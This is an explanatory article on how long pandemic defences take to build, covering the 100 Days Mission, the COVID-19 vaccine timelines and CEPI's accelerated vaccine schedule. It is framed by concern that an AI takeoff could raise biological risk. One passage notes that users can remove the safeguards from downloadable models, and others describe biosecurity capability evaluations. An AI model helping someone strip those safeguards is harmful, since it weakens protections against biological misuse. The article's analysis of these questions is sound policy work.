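# Biodefense lead times and the 100 Days Mission: how long pandemic defences take to build

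## What pandemic defences consist of and why their timing matters for AI

Pandemic defences are the systems and supplies that stop a new infectious disease from spreading, or limit its harm if it does. They include disease surveillance, tests, vaccines, drugs, respirators and clean indoor air. The best-known target is the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready for initial authorisation and manufacture at scale within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat.

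Artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up work on pandemic defences, but it may also make biological attacks and accidents more likely. Both effects would be strongest during a *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last range from months to decades. A takeoff lasting months is the hardest to plan for. Could the world finish its pandemic defences in that time, or must most of the work start well before?

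*Biological hardening* means building up detection, vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and clean air until a natural or deliberate pandemic can do far less harm. How soon a country can finish depends on each defence's *build time*, which is the time needed to put it in place before any outbreak. Build time is easy to confuse with *response time*, which is the time from recognizing an outbreak until a defence already in place takes effect.

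The Mission's 100 days are a response time, and building the defences behind that response takes far longer. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership's *100 Days Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021), which set out the Mission for the G7, proposed being ready within five years but acknowledged that some pathogens would need many years of work before a 100-day response became possible. Even the COVID-19 vaccines had a head start, because researchers already had prototypes against SARS and MERS, which are caused by related coronaviruses.

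Suppose a defence takes five years to build at the usual pace and an AI takeoff lasts twelve months. To finish by the end of the takeoff, people would have to work five times faster throughout it or start four years before it. If AI only doubled their speed during the takeoff, they would still have to start three years before it.

### The case that AI raises biological risk, and the doubts

Few people have the expertise to do large-scale harm with biology, and the main concern about AI is that it gives more people this expertise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of the relevant knowledge. In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

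Three leading AI companies took precautions in 2025. OpenAI rated two of its systems, GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, as "high capability" and switched on the matching safeguards for the first time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, and Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early-warning alert. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they lacked definitive evidence of danger.

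In April 2026, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of experts from several countries, warned that advances in AI were reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). In September, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). This is Anthropic's own account, and "could have supported" does not establish what the scientists intended.

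OpenAI now tests its models for research ability as well as knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of whether GPT-6.2 can predict the results of unpublished experiments and invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI tests for inventiveness because inventiveness could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee.

Accidents are a further worry. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that AI will increase the volume of biological work and draw in hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories. Even those who mean no harm may lack the training or equipment to handle dangerous material safely.

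Sceptics answer that a beginner needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill as well as knowledge. Their best evidence is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of tasks relevant to virology. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) of the time, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

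With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of every task and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit to beginners from mid-2025 models. For work at a computer, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed experts as well as novices with only the internet.

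Another reply is that beginners are the wrong people to study. According to a summary of the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, help to experts matters more for the worst outcomes and will come first. The trial of novices cannot show whether that is true, or what would happen in a takeoff, which by definition produces systems far stronger than those in the trial. Direct evidence will remain scarce because laws and treaties limit what researchers may test, and many must use harmless substitute tasks.

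The case for stronger pandemic defences does not depend on how this dispute ends. Pandemics also arise naturally, without any help from AI, and a defence that works against a natural outbreak will often work against a deliberate one. Safeguards inside AI systems also leave gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards, and users can remove the safeguards from models they can freely download. The report describes the use of AI for detection, vaccines and drugs as a key part of the answer. Some companies have begun to offer such help. Google widened access to some of its AI tools for governments and researchers in July 2026, according to International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Is Preparing For AI's Biggest Risk* (2026).

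### The layers of defence

Detection comes first, because tests, vaccines and most drugs depend on knowing what the pathogen is. Doctors may notice a cluster of unusual illness, or a laboratory may find an unfamiliar virus by *metagenomic sequencing*, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so the laboratory doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. Once scientists have the pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design a test that shows who carries it, and health workers can then isolate those people and trace their contacts.

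Vaccines prepare the immune system before infection. Drugs treat people who are already ill, and some can also prevent infection. Most of these products work against only one pathogen or a few close relatives, so much of the preparation goes into predicting which pathogens might cause a pandemic. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership counted at least 25 virus families with members that can cause human disease, any of which could in theory produce the next pandemic. Drugs that act against many viruses would make accurate prediction less important, but they also take years to develop.

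A respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes, stops airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus on them. Ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light in buildings also work against unidentified viruses. These defences can therefore be used very quickly, provided that the respirators are already in a warehouse and the equipment is already in the building.

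These layers matter most in the weeks when no vaccine exists. If the number of infections doubled every five days, it would double 20 times in 100 days, growing about a millionfold. No real epidemic would keep that pace for long, because people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of people to infect. But infections can still multiply so much in 100 days that a vaccine ready on day 100 cannot be the only defence. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership called distancing, contact tracing and protective equipment essential during those 100 days, though its plan covered only tests, treatments and vaccines.

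### How a vaccine reaches people

Many developers begin with a *vaccine platform*, a reusable way of making vaccines in which only the part specific to the pathogen changes. An mRNA vaccine, for example, carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. To target a different virus, developers swap the instructions and keep most of the recipe. They then test the candidate vaccine in the laboratory and in animals.

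Trials in people normally run in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the vaccine to a few dozen healthy volunteers to look for side effects and find a suitable dose. In Phase 2, they give it to several hundred people and measure the immune response more fully. Phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease. Thousands or tens of thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a comparison injection, and researchers count how many in each group fall ill. Efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine reduces the illness rate. If 100 people fall ill in the comparison group and 10 in a vaccinated group of the same size, efficacy is 90%. Researchers cannot get a clear answer until enough people have fallen ill, so the trial's length depends on the outbreak as much as on them.

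A regulator then examines the results. A full licence requires extensive evidence on safety, efficacy and manufacturing quality. During a crisis the regulator can instead grant *emergency authorisation*, which permits the use of an unlicensed product on less evidence.

The whole sequence is slow. A new vaccine often takes up to 15 years, according to the Pandemic Preparedness Partnership. *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit*, CEPI's account of a March 2022 meeting, reports that the fastest vaccine before COVID-19 took nearly five years and the first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is an international funder of vaccines against epidemic diseases.

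At that meeting Sarah Gilbert, a vaccine scientist at the University of Oxford, pointed out that a 100-day schedule leaves no time for Phase 3 trials like those of 2020. Regulators would need another basis for emergency approval, and in 2022 they did not yet have one. CEPI expected them to clear a vaccine for high-risk groups based on early signs of efficacy while large trials continued. The most useful sign would be an *immune marker of protection*, a measurable response (such as an antibody level) that predicts whether a vaccinated person is protected. Finding such a marker usually takes earlier research on the same virus or a close relative, so this faster route to approval also takes time to prepare.

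Vaccines have to be manufactured as well as authorised. A factory has to make the active ingredient, fill vials with it and check each batch, and even a shortage of rubber stoppers can delay production. To save time, companies can use *at-risk manufacturing*, which means making doses before anyone knows whether the vaccine works and accepting that they may have to throw them away. Health services must then ship the vaccine, often at low temperatures, and find staff to give it. Recipients are protected only after their immune systems have responded, which typically takes a week or two.

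### Where the 100 Days Mission came from and what it covers

The target began with a US$3.5 billion, five-year plan that CEPI (2021) launched on 10 March 2021. The plan included a "moonshot" to cut vaccine development to 100 days, about a third of the time the COVID-19 vaccines had taken. Much of the money was for work before any outbreak. CEPI proposed to take a library of *prototype vaccines*, each against one representative of a dangerous virus family, through Phase 1 trials, so that developers could adapt them when a related virus appeared. It also planned to prepare trial networks, laboratories and factories.

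The reasoning was that even vaccines developed in record time had come too late. By the time the first people received a COVID-19 vaccine, countries had confirmed 68 million cases and 1.5 million deaths, according to the Asian Development Bank. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* includes an estimate by modellers at Imperial College London that vaccines available within 100 days of the release of the virus's genetic sequence would have averted 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Averting those deaths would have depended on supply and delivery as well as quick authorisation.

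In February 2021 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, asked the G7 to find ways of developing tests, treatments and vaccines faster. A group of experts from industry, science and international organisations took up the task, led by Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, and extended CEPI's vaccine target to tests and treatments. The group reported on 12 June, during the G7 summit at Carbis Bay in Cornwall. In their communiqué, the G7 leaders (2021) pledged to support science in a mission to shorten development "from 300 to 100 days". By December the G20, a wider group of large economies, had also backed the mission, according to the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* (2021).

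The 100-day target differs by product. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership wanted accurate, approved rapid tests, an initial set of treatments, and vaccines "ready to be produced at scale for global deployment" by day 100. CEPI describes the target as a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and manufacturing at scale. Neither definition requires anyone outside a trial to have received a dose.

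The starting point varies too. The G7 version counts from when the World Health Organization declares a public health emergency of international concern, while CEPI has counted from the sequencing of the pathogen. The same COVID-19 vaccine took 307 days by the first count and 326 by the second. Neither count includes the time a disease spreads before it is identified. Anyone judging a claim of 100-day readiness therefore needs to know which event started the count and how many doses existed when it ended.

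Many people can remain unprotected long after a vaccine is authorised. When Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was authorised, the company had 20 million doses, enough to give 10 million people two doses each. In March 2022, about fifteen months after the first COVID-19 vaccine came into use, 83% of people in Africa had not received a dose.

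## How the COVID-19 vaccines were made in under a year

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The first two vaccines authorised by a strict regulator both used mRNA. Moderna, an American company, developed one with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the German company BioNTech developed the other with Pfizer.

The table below counts days from 11 January. Its dates come from Moderna, from BioNTech's *Project Lightspeed* and from CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), a study of ten COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna's often-quoted figures of 42 days to deliver a first batch and 63 days to the first injection are two days shorter than those in the table because they count from 13 January, when Moderna's scientists settled the design.

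| Day | Date in 2020 | Vaccine | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 January | Both | Chinese authorities share the sequence |
| 2 | 13 January | Moderna | Scientists finalise the design |
| 16 | 27 January | Pfizer-BioNTech | BioNTech starts its programme |
| 27 | 7 February | Moderna | Factory finishes the first trial batch |
| 44 | 24 February | Moderna | Batch ships after testing |
| 65 | 16 March | Moderna | First volunteer receives a dose (Phase 1) |
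| 103 | 23 April | Pfizer-BioNTech | First trial begins (Phase 1/2) |
| 139 | 29 May | Moderna | Phase 2 begins |
| 198 | 27 July | Both | Phase 3 begins (a joint Phase 2/3 for Pfizer-BioNTech) |
| 269 | 6 October | Pfizer-BioNTech | European regulator receives the first data |
| 312 | 18 November | Pfizer-BioNTech | Final result shows 95% efficacy |
| 326 | 2 December | Pfizer-BioNTech | UK authorises the vaccine |
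| 342 | 18 December | Moderna | US authorises the vaccine |

Part of Pfizer-BioNTech's 16-day lead came from the difference between regulators. The US authorised its vaccine on 11 December, only a week before Moderna's.

### Where the time went

Moderna and the NIH took two days to design their vaccine. Making, testing and delivering the first batch took another 42 days, and 21 more passed before a volunteer received a dose. The early trials then lasted 133 days, and Phase 3 and the regulator's review took the final 144. Faster design could therefore have saved at most two of the 342 days, while human trials and their review took 277, about four-fifths of the total.

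A project's *critical path* is the chain of steps that sets its total length, so shortening any other step saves no time. For both the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines, the critical path ran mainly through human trials, and a head start before the trials could easily be lost during them. Moderna gave its first dose 38 days before BioNTech did, yet both vaccines entered Phase 3 on the same day. Moderna ran Phase 1 and Phase 2 as separate trials and took 19 weeks to get from its first dose to Phase 3. Pfizer and BioNTech took 13 weeks, testing several candidates side by side in one trial and then going straight into a combined Phase 2/3.

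The early trials were slow partly because volunteers needed two doses 28 days apart, and researchers then had to wait for the immune response. According to slides Moderna (2020) presented in August, Phase 3 could not start without safety and immune results from after the second dose in Phase 1, a safety report from Phase 2, and animal studies. The animal studies had to show that the vaccine was protective and did not make later infection worse, as some older vaccines against measles and respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections, had done in children.

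Phase 3 also involved waiting. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, Moderna's trial enrolled 30,420 people at 99 American centres and counted only illness that began at least 14 days after the second dose, so no volunteer could contribute a case to the main result in the first six weeks after joining. The researchers then had to wait for people to catch the virus in daily life. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* records 185 cases in the comparison group and 11 in the vaccinated group, which gives an efficacy of 94%. Those cases amounted to fewer than one volunteer in 150. The researchers also had to follow volunteers for side effects, and the median follow-up was two months.

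### The slower vaccines

The other eight vaccines in CEPI's study took between 354 and 706 days. Some use a *viral vector*, a harmless virus that carries genetic instructions into cells. Others contain the whole inactivated coronavirus, and Novavax's contains a protein from the coronavirus. The last column shows the first authorisation by a strict regulator or emergency listing by the World Health Organization (WHO).

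| Vaccine | Type | Phase 3 began | First national authorisation | Strict regulator or WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Day 138 (Phase 2/3) | Day 354 | Day 354 |
| Gamaleya (Sputnik V) | Viral vector | Day 240 | Day 213 | Day 376 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | Day 240 | Day 413 | Day 413 |
| CanSino | Viral vector | Day 248 | Day 411 | Day 436 |
| Sinopharm | Inactivated | Day 186 | Day 193 | Day 482 |
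| Sinovac | Inactivated | Day 192 | Day 231 | Day 507 |
| Bharat Biotech | Inactivated | Day 305 | Day 357 | Day 662 |
| Novavax | Protein | Day 257 | Day 660 | Day 706 |

The ranking depends heavily on what counts as authorisation. China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine on day 193 and Russia authorised Sputnik V on day 213, long before the UK authorised a vaccine. Both countries relied only on safety and immune data, without Phase 3 results showing that the vaccines prevented disease. Comparisons of development times therefore need to account for the evidence each regulator had.

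Vaccines that didn't use mRNA also reached trials quickly. Sinopharm and Sinovac used one of the oldest methods of making vaccines and still started Phase 3 slightly before Moderna. AstraZeneca began its late-stage trial 60 days before Moderna but won authorisation 12 days after it. AstraZeneca ran late-stage trials in Brazil and South Africa because case numbers were low in the northern hemisphere and it expected more infections in those countries. Novavax started Phase 3 trials 59 days after Moderna and won authorisation 364 days after it, so most of its delay came after it had a vaccine worth testing.

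### What made the speed possible

The two-day design relied on years of earlier work. Coronaviruses enter cells using a *spike protein* on their surface, which changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the spike in its pre-fusion shape. Researchers studying MERS had found that two small changes to the protein would lock it in that shape. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, report that they made the same two changes to the new virus's spike within 24 hours of seeing its sequence, without running a new experiment first. Production for human trials began within five days, before the animal tests.

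The platforms were also ready. Moderna had already put nine other vaccines against infectious diseases into human trials, with more than 1,400 participants. Public money had paid for some of this work. In 2016 a US agency awarded Moderna up to US$125 million to develop Zika vaccines. According to Boston magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, the Zika vaccine had taken ten months, a company record at the time. Moderna and the NIH began work on the new coronavirus as a practice run to see how quickly they could respond to a dangerous virus.

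Once trials began, most of the time saved came from running stages in parallel. Developers normally finish one stage before paying for the next because most vaccines fail. Wellcome Trust's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022) estimates that about 16% of candidates ever reach the market. Working in sequence limits the money lost when a vaccine fails, but it takes years. In 2020 governments covered much of the possible loss, so companies could plan later trials, expand factories and prepare their applications before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

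Companies prepared to manufacture vaccines before trials had shown that they worked. Moderna won a US government award of up to US$483 million in April 2020. On 1 May, before Phase 2 had begun, it announced a deal with the Swiss manufacturer Lonza, with a goal of up to a billion doses a year, according to Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020). On the day Phase 3 started, BioNTech (2020) announced plans to supply up to 100 million doses by the end of 2020. This at-risk manufacturing did little to shorten Phase 3, but it allowed vaccination to start soon after authorisation. Production on the scale the world needed took much longer to build up in 2021.

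Companies also saved time between stages, when a project waits for a committee to meet or for one department to hand work to another. CEPI estimated that companies cut about 12 months of such waiting to less than three weeks. They removed layers of management, gave specialists the power to decide, and let teams proceed on incomplete data. Moderna's teams met the chief executive every day. Pfizer had its trial data ready for analysis within 22 hours of the last entries, a job that usually takes three to six weeks.

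Regulators also used *rolling review*, in which they read each set of results as it arrives. Ordinarily, they start reading only after the developer submits a complete file. The UK regulator had been receiving Pfizer and BioNTech's data for almost six weeks when the companies got their final result, and it authorised the vaccine two weeks later. Filing and review took less than a month for the first COVID-19 vaccines, compared with about 12 months for older vaccines. Phase 3 took about four months, compared with 26 to 48 months for the shingles, human papillomavirus, pneumococcal and Ebola vaccines that CEPI used as its benchmark.

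It is hard to say how much each of these changes contributed, because they all happened together. CEPI and the Wellcome Trust both relied heavily on interviews with people who had worked on vaccines, many of whom were describing their own success. The broad explanation is still convincing, because the dates confirm that trials overlapped and that factories were preparing before the results came in. The figure of 12 months of waiting is less certain.

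Some of the speed also came from moving staff to COVID-19 from other projects. The Wellcome Trust found that this delayed work on other vaccines and drugs, and that the workload strained regulators. An agency can give one product sole priority for a few months, but not every product.

### What was lucky about this virus

Good preparation would have helped less against a different pathogen. The coronavirus had two well-studied relatives, and the immune response to its spike protein turned out to give strong protection. Because the vaccines worked so well, the difference between the vaccinated and control groups in each trial became clear after fewer than 200 cases. A trial of a vaccine with 50% efficacy would have needed more cases to produce an equally clear result.

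The trials also needed the virus to be spreading widely. If infections in Moderna's trial had been a tenth as common, the researchers would have needed about ten times as many volunteers, or far more time, to collect the same number of cases. BioNTech chose trial areas where it expected the virus to spread. Future outbreaks will involve a trade-off, because measures that slow an infection also slow the trial of a vaccine against it.

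Who fell ill also affected how quickly the vaccines were made. COVID-19 was most dangerous to older adults, and the Wellcome Trust suggests that regulators and companies might have accepted less risk if it had mainly harmed children. The disease also disrupted rich countries, which had the money to respond. By comparison, spending on pneumococcal and tuberculosis vaccines was less than 1% of spending on COVID-19 vaccines.

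HIV is the best-known case in which speed was not enough. Scientists identified the virus in the early 1980s, but nearly four decades of work had not produced a licensed vaccine by the time the COVID-19 vaccines arrived. Researchers knew to target HIV's outer protein, which, as Corbett and colleagues note, belongs to the same class as the coronavirus spike. But HIV mutates very quickly and inserts itself into the DNA of the cells it infects. Almost nobody's immune system clears it, so vaccine designers have no natural recovery to imitate. Overlapping the trial phases or starting production early would not have solved these problems and would only have shown sooner, and at greater cost, that a candidate had failed.

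Tuberculosis is a less clear example, because poor funding and difficult biology have both held back its vaccines. The bacterium grows slowly in the laboratory, the infection can last for years, and researchers have few tests that measure immunity to it. In 2022 the Wellcome Trust estimated that the three most promising candidates were at least 15 to 20 years from authorisation.

During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, regulators approved vaccines 153 days after the first case was detected, less than half the time the first COVID-19 vaccine took. Manufacturers already updated their influenza vaccines every year, so they only had to put a new strain into a familiar product, and regulators had agreed on much of the procedure in advance.

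### How fast a repeat of 2020 could be

No single developer did everything as quickly as possible in 2020. CEPI estimated that a vaccine would take about 250 to 300 days if one developer combined the best practice from all of them and still completed a Phase 3 trial before authorisation.

| Stage | COVID-19 vaccines | CEPI's estimate with best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory tests and first trial batch | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks |
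| Early human trials | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks |
| Phase 3 | 16 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Filing and review | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |

The estimates for the four stages add up to 36 to 40 weeks, or roughly 250 to 280 days. CEPI also hoped to save two to four weeks by enrolling Phase 3 volunteers sooner after the early results. The largest saving comes before anyone gets a dose. Phase 3 barely changes, because the fastest companies had already used most of the available shortcuts.

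The estimate assumes that developers have experience with a related pathogen, that a fast platform already exists or is in development, and that nothing limits the supply of doses for trials. CEPI based most of the estimated time savings on interviews with industry experts instead of direct observation, and it warned that the schedule would not be this tight without a great deal of preparation. For an unfamiliar virus, or one that infects few people near the trial sites, even 300 days could be too optimistic.

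A new vaccine that took 250 days would arrive 76 days sooner than Pfizer and BioNTech's did, and one that took 300 days would arrive only 26 days sooner. CEPI's shortened Phase 3 trial alone would take 105 days, which is longer than the 100-day schedule.

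## The 100-day vaccine plan, step by step

To meet the 100-day target, CEPI wants regulators to authorise a vaccine for the people at highest risk before a full Phase 3 trial has finished. CEPI set out the schedule in 2022, in the same study that measured how long the COVID-19 vaccines took. Developers would have about 30 days to adapt a prototype vaccine and make the first batches for trials, then about 60 days to gather evidence from human trials. Regulators would have the last 10 days to decide. Trials would continue while the first people received the vaccine.

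CEPI compares cutting vaccine development to 100 days with the shortening of Formula 1 pit stops, which used to last well over a minute and now take less than two seconds. Racing teams did this by redesigning their cars and tools and by practising. Developers and regulators would likewise have to do most of the work on a 100-day vaccine before the outbreak.

| Phase | Work that runs in parallel | What must exist on day 0 |
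|---|---|---|
| First 30 days: adapt and manufacture | Design the vaccine, make trial batches, adapt laboratory tests, find out who is most at risk, start large-scale production | A prototype vaccine from the same virus family, a familiar platform, a working factory with raw materials |
| Next 60 days: gather evidence | Vaccinate a growing number of volunteers, run animal studies, send results to regulators as they arrive | Safety and dosing data from the prototype, trial sites with approved protocols, a trusted immune marker |
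| Last 10 days: review | Finish the regulator's review, agree on follow-up studies, check the first commercial batches | Agreed standards of evidence, a safety file on the platform, enough regulatory staff |

### From recognition to the first batches

Designing the vaccine is the quickest step. If a prototype already exists, CEPI expects the design to take about two days, as it did for Moderna in 2020. Factories can then start making the trial batches. Meanwhile, laboratories use blood serum from people who have recovered from the disease to adapt their *assays*, the tests that measure a person's immune response. Epidemiologists estimate how the disease spreads, how often it kills and whom it harms most. Regulators need those estimates to decide how much uncertainty about a vaccine they can accept.

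Developers normally finish animal studies of a vaccine's toxic effects and where it goes in the body before giving anyone a first dose. Under the 100-day plan, these studies run alongside the first human trial, and earlier results from the prototype and the platform justify starting the trial before they finish. Large-scale at-risk manufacturing also begins in the first month. CEPI estimates that overlapping the manufacturing steps saves about two months.

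The 30-day figure is shorter than CEPI's estimates for the individual tasks. CEPI expects the assays to take five weeks under ideal conditions and the trial batches to take five to seven. Trials then take eight weeks and review takes one, for a total of 98 days if the batches take five weeks and 112 if they take seven. In 2020 Moderna shipped its first batch on day 44, so a developer would have to be nine days faster than Moderna to stay on schedule. One contaminated batch or late delivery could push authorisation past day 100.

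Some delays arise outside manufacturing. For some virus families, scientists don't yet know which part of the virus a vaccine should target. Early in an outbreak, there may also be too few recovered patients to supply serum for the assays.

### Sixty days of evidence and ten of review

Developers would skip the usual search for a dose. They would choose one or two dose levels that had worked for the prototype and test them in a rapidly growing group of volunteers. Because some candidates will fail, CEPI wants trials that compare several vaccines against a shared control group, which would also let fewer volunteers receive a dummy injection. Companies may be reluctant to join, since a direct comparison could show that a competitor's product is better. Another drawback is that merging the trial phases removes the points at which developers would normally stop and check the results.

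The final review can take 10 days only if regulators have used rolling review, which should leave them little to settle beyond the product's labelling and the further studies the developer must carry out. CEPI estimates that agreeing on procedures before an outbreak could save about a month. It warns that very few regulators have the staff to work this closely with many developers at once.

Because 100 days is too short to find out whether a vaccine keeps for a year, manufacturers would print the date of manufacture on the label instead of an expiry date and work out the shelf life as stored doses aged. Regulators would extend the authorisation in stages to people at lower risk, as evidence came in from continuing trials and the first people vaccinated.

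### Authorising a vaccine on immune markers

The plan saves most of its time by changing the evidence used for the first authorisation. If an immune marker of protection is known, researchers can measure volunteers' antibodies instead of waiting for some volunteers to fall ill. A full immune response usually takes 14 to 21 days to appear. CEPI hopes researchers will find markers that predict protection earlier.

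Regulators already accept this kind of evidence for some vaccines. Manufacturers update influenza vaccines each season without a new trial to test whether they prevent illness. The US Food and Drug Administration also gave fast-track status to a vaccine against chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, after agreeing to judge it by immune response. In both cases, regulators had time to choose the immune marker before they needed it.

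The early Russian and Chinese authorisations of COVID-19 vaccines are a weaker precedent. CEPI notes that they caused no evident harm, but no strict regulator followed the same path. The lack of evident harm also does not show that the immune data correctly predicted how well the vaccines would work.

The case for starting with people at highest risk is that they can benefit even from a vaccine with an undetected side effect that would make it harmful to others. To use invented numbers, suppose a nurse has a 10% chance of catching a disease that kills 10% of those infected. A vaccine with 50% efficacy would prevent five deaths among every 1,000 such nurses. Even if an undetected side effect killed one in 1,000, the nurses would be better off with the vaccine. Now suppose a young adult has a 1% chance of infection and a 0.1% chance of dying if infected. The same vaccine would prevent one death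 among every 200,000 such people, and the same side effect would kill 200 of them.

### Immunobridging, single doses and challenge trials

*Immunobridging* means using the immune response a vaccine produces to infer that it protects people, based on a link between response and protection that researchers have established elsewhere. In the version most relevant here, the link comes from animals. Researchers vaccinate animals, expose them to the virus and find the antibody level above which the animals stay healthy. They then vaccinate people and check whether their antibodies reach a comparable level.

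The inference can fail if animals and people fight the virus in different ways, or if the antibodies that researchers measure accompany protection without causing it. A marker from a related virus can also fail to predict protection. CEPI points out that even variants of the COVID-19 virus differed in how well they escaped existing immunity. For many viruses, researchers have neither a reliable marker nor a good animal model.

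A single-dose vaccine removes the three-to-four-week wait between injections and halves the number of doses factories must make and clinics must give. But protection from some single-dose vaccines fades quickly. Developers might instead give two doses and predict the final response from blood taken after the first, though a marker measured that early may be a poor predictor of protection after the second.

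In a *human challenge trial*, researchers vaccinate volunteers and deliberately expose them to the pathogen. They don't have to wait for chance infections, so they can get an answer from far fewer people. But they must first find a dose of the pathogen that infects people reliably without making them dangerously ill, and this work currently takes too long to help in a new outbreak. There may also be no treatment for a volunteer who becomes seriously ill.

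Challenge trials are therefore least suitable for the most urgent outbreaks. CEPI considers them appropriate only for diseases with a low death rate, which is hard to measure in the first weeks of an outbreak. It would reserve the fastest route, authorisation based on early immune markers, for very serious outbreaks, such as those of a highly lethal and highly contagious disease. A disease that serious would usually be too dangerous to give to volunteers.

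### How the schedule changes with the pathogen

CEPI expects to reach 100 days only for a pathogen that closely resembles one researchers already know well. The length of the schedule depends on whether earlier safety and dosing data can replace the Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials, and whether developers can shorten Phase 3 through either a single-dose trial or immunobridging from animals.

| | Well-understood candidate | Related pathogen, limited data | Unknown pathogen |
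|---|---|---|---|
| Can earlier data replace Phase 1 and 2? | Yes | No | No |
| Can developers shorten Phase 3? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design and first batches | 5–7 weeks | 5–7 weeks | 5–7 weeks |
| Merged Phase 1/2 trial | None | 7–8 weeks | 7–8 weeks |
| Phase 3 trial or immunobridging | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 15–16 weeks |
| Regulator's review | 1–2 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Total | 100 days | 150–180 days | 200–230 days |

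Suppose health officials recognise a new respiratory virus on 1 January and every stage takes the shortest time in the table. If the virus is a close relative of the one that causes COVID-19, developers can choose a dose from existing data. They have trial batches on 5 February and results on 2 April, and the regulator authorises the vaccine for people at high risk on 9 April.

If the virus instead belongs to a family whose prototype vaccine few people have received, design and manufacturing take just as long. Developers then need a merged Phase 1/2 trial, ending on 26 March, to check safety and find a dose. A shortened Phase 3 trial finishes on 21 May, and authorisation follows on 11 June.

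If nobody has made a vaccine against a similar pathogen, the regulator will want a two-dose Phase 3 trial like those of 2020. That trial ends on 9 July, and authorisation comes on 30 July, or on 27 August with the longer estimates in the table.

The schedule for an unknown pathogen is still faster than the 250 to 300 days that CEPI estimated for a well-run repeat of 2020. Nearly all the difference comes from the early human trials, which shrink from 13–15 weeks to 7–8. Enrolling volunteers in the merged trial takes about a week, and the doses are three to four weeks apart. Researchers then wait two weeks to measure the immune response and spend up to a week on the analysis.

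The eight-week Phase 3 trial is a more doubtful assumption. CEPI allows one to two weeks to enrol thousands of volunteers and two more before researchers start counting infections. The first symptoms take another week to appear, the worst cases take at least two more weeks to reach hospital, and analysis takes one. These steps fill seven or eight weeks, which leaves a week at most to wait for more cases. A trial that short could work only if the infection were very common around the trial sites or the number of volunteers were enormous.

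An engineered pathogen could fall under any of the three schedules. If it were a modified form of a well-studied virus, researchers might still be able to use the existing platform, dosing data and animal models. But regulators could not assume that antibodies that protect against the natural virus would also protect against the modified one. Planners should therefore treat 200 to 230 days as the minimum for an engineered or unfamiliar pathogen. All three schedules also assume that the vaccine will be fairly simple to design, and the long failure to produce an HIV vaccine shows that it may not be.

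### Criticisms of the mission

Many specialists doubt that the plan will work. Pencelli, Clemens and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic preparedness and response*, surveyed 85 experts in vaccines and public health in late 2023 and found that 39 were sceptical and 29 believed the Mission would succeed. Among experts from high-income countries, 33 of 57 expected failure, compared with 5 of 27 from low- and middle-income countries. The researchers chose whom to invite and CEPI helped to prepare the questionnaire, so the exact figures mean little, and the reasons people gave are more useful.

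The most widely shared technical doubt was about immune markers. Eighty of the 85 said identifying one within 100 days would be difficult or impossible, and the researchers report a view that this work should have lower priority. CEPI's answer is to find markers before an outbreak by studying related viruses, so researchers only have to confirm that a known marker still applies. This is a good answer for the best-studied virus families. For the many viruses without a usable marker, regulators would need a trial that counts cases of illness, and the 100-day schedule would no longer apply.

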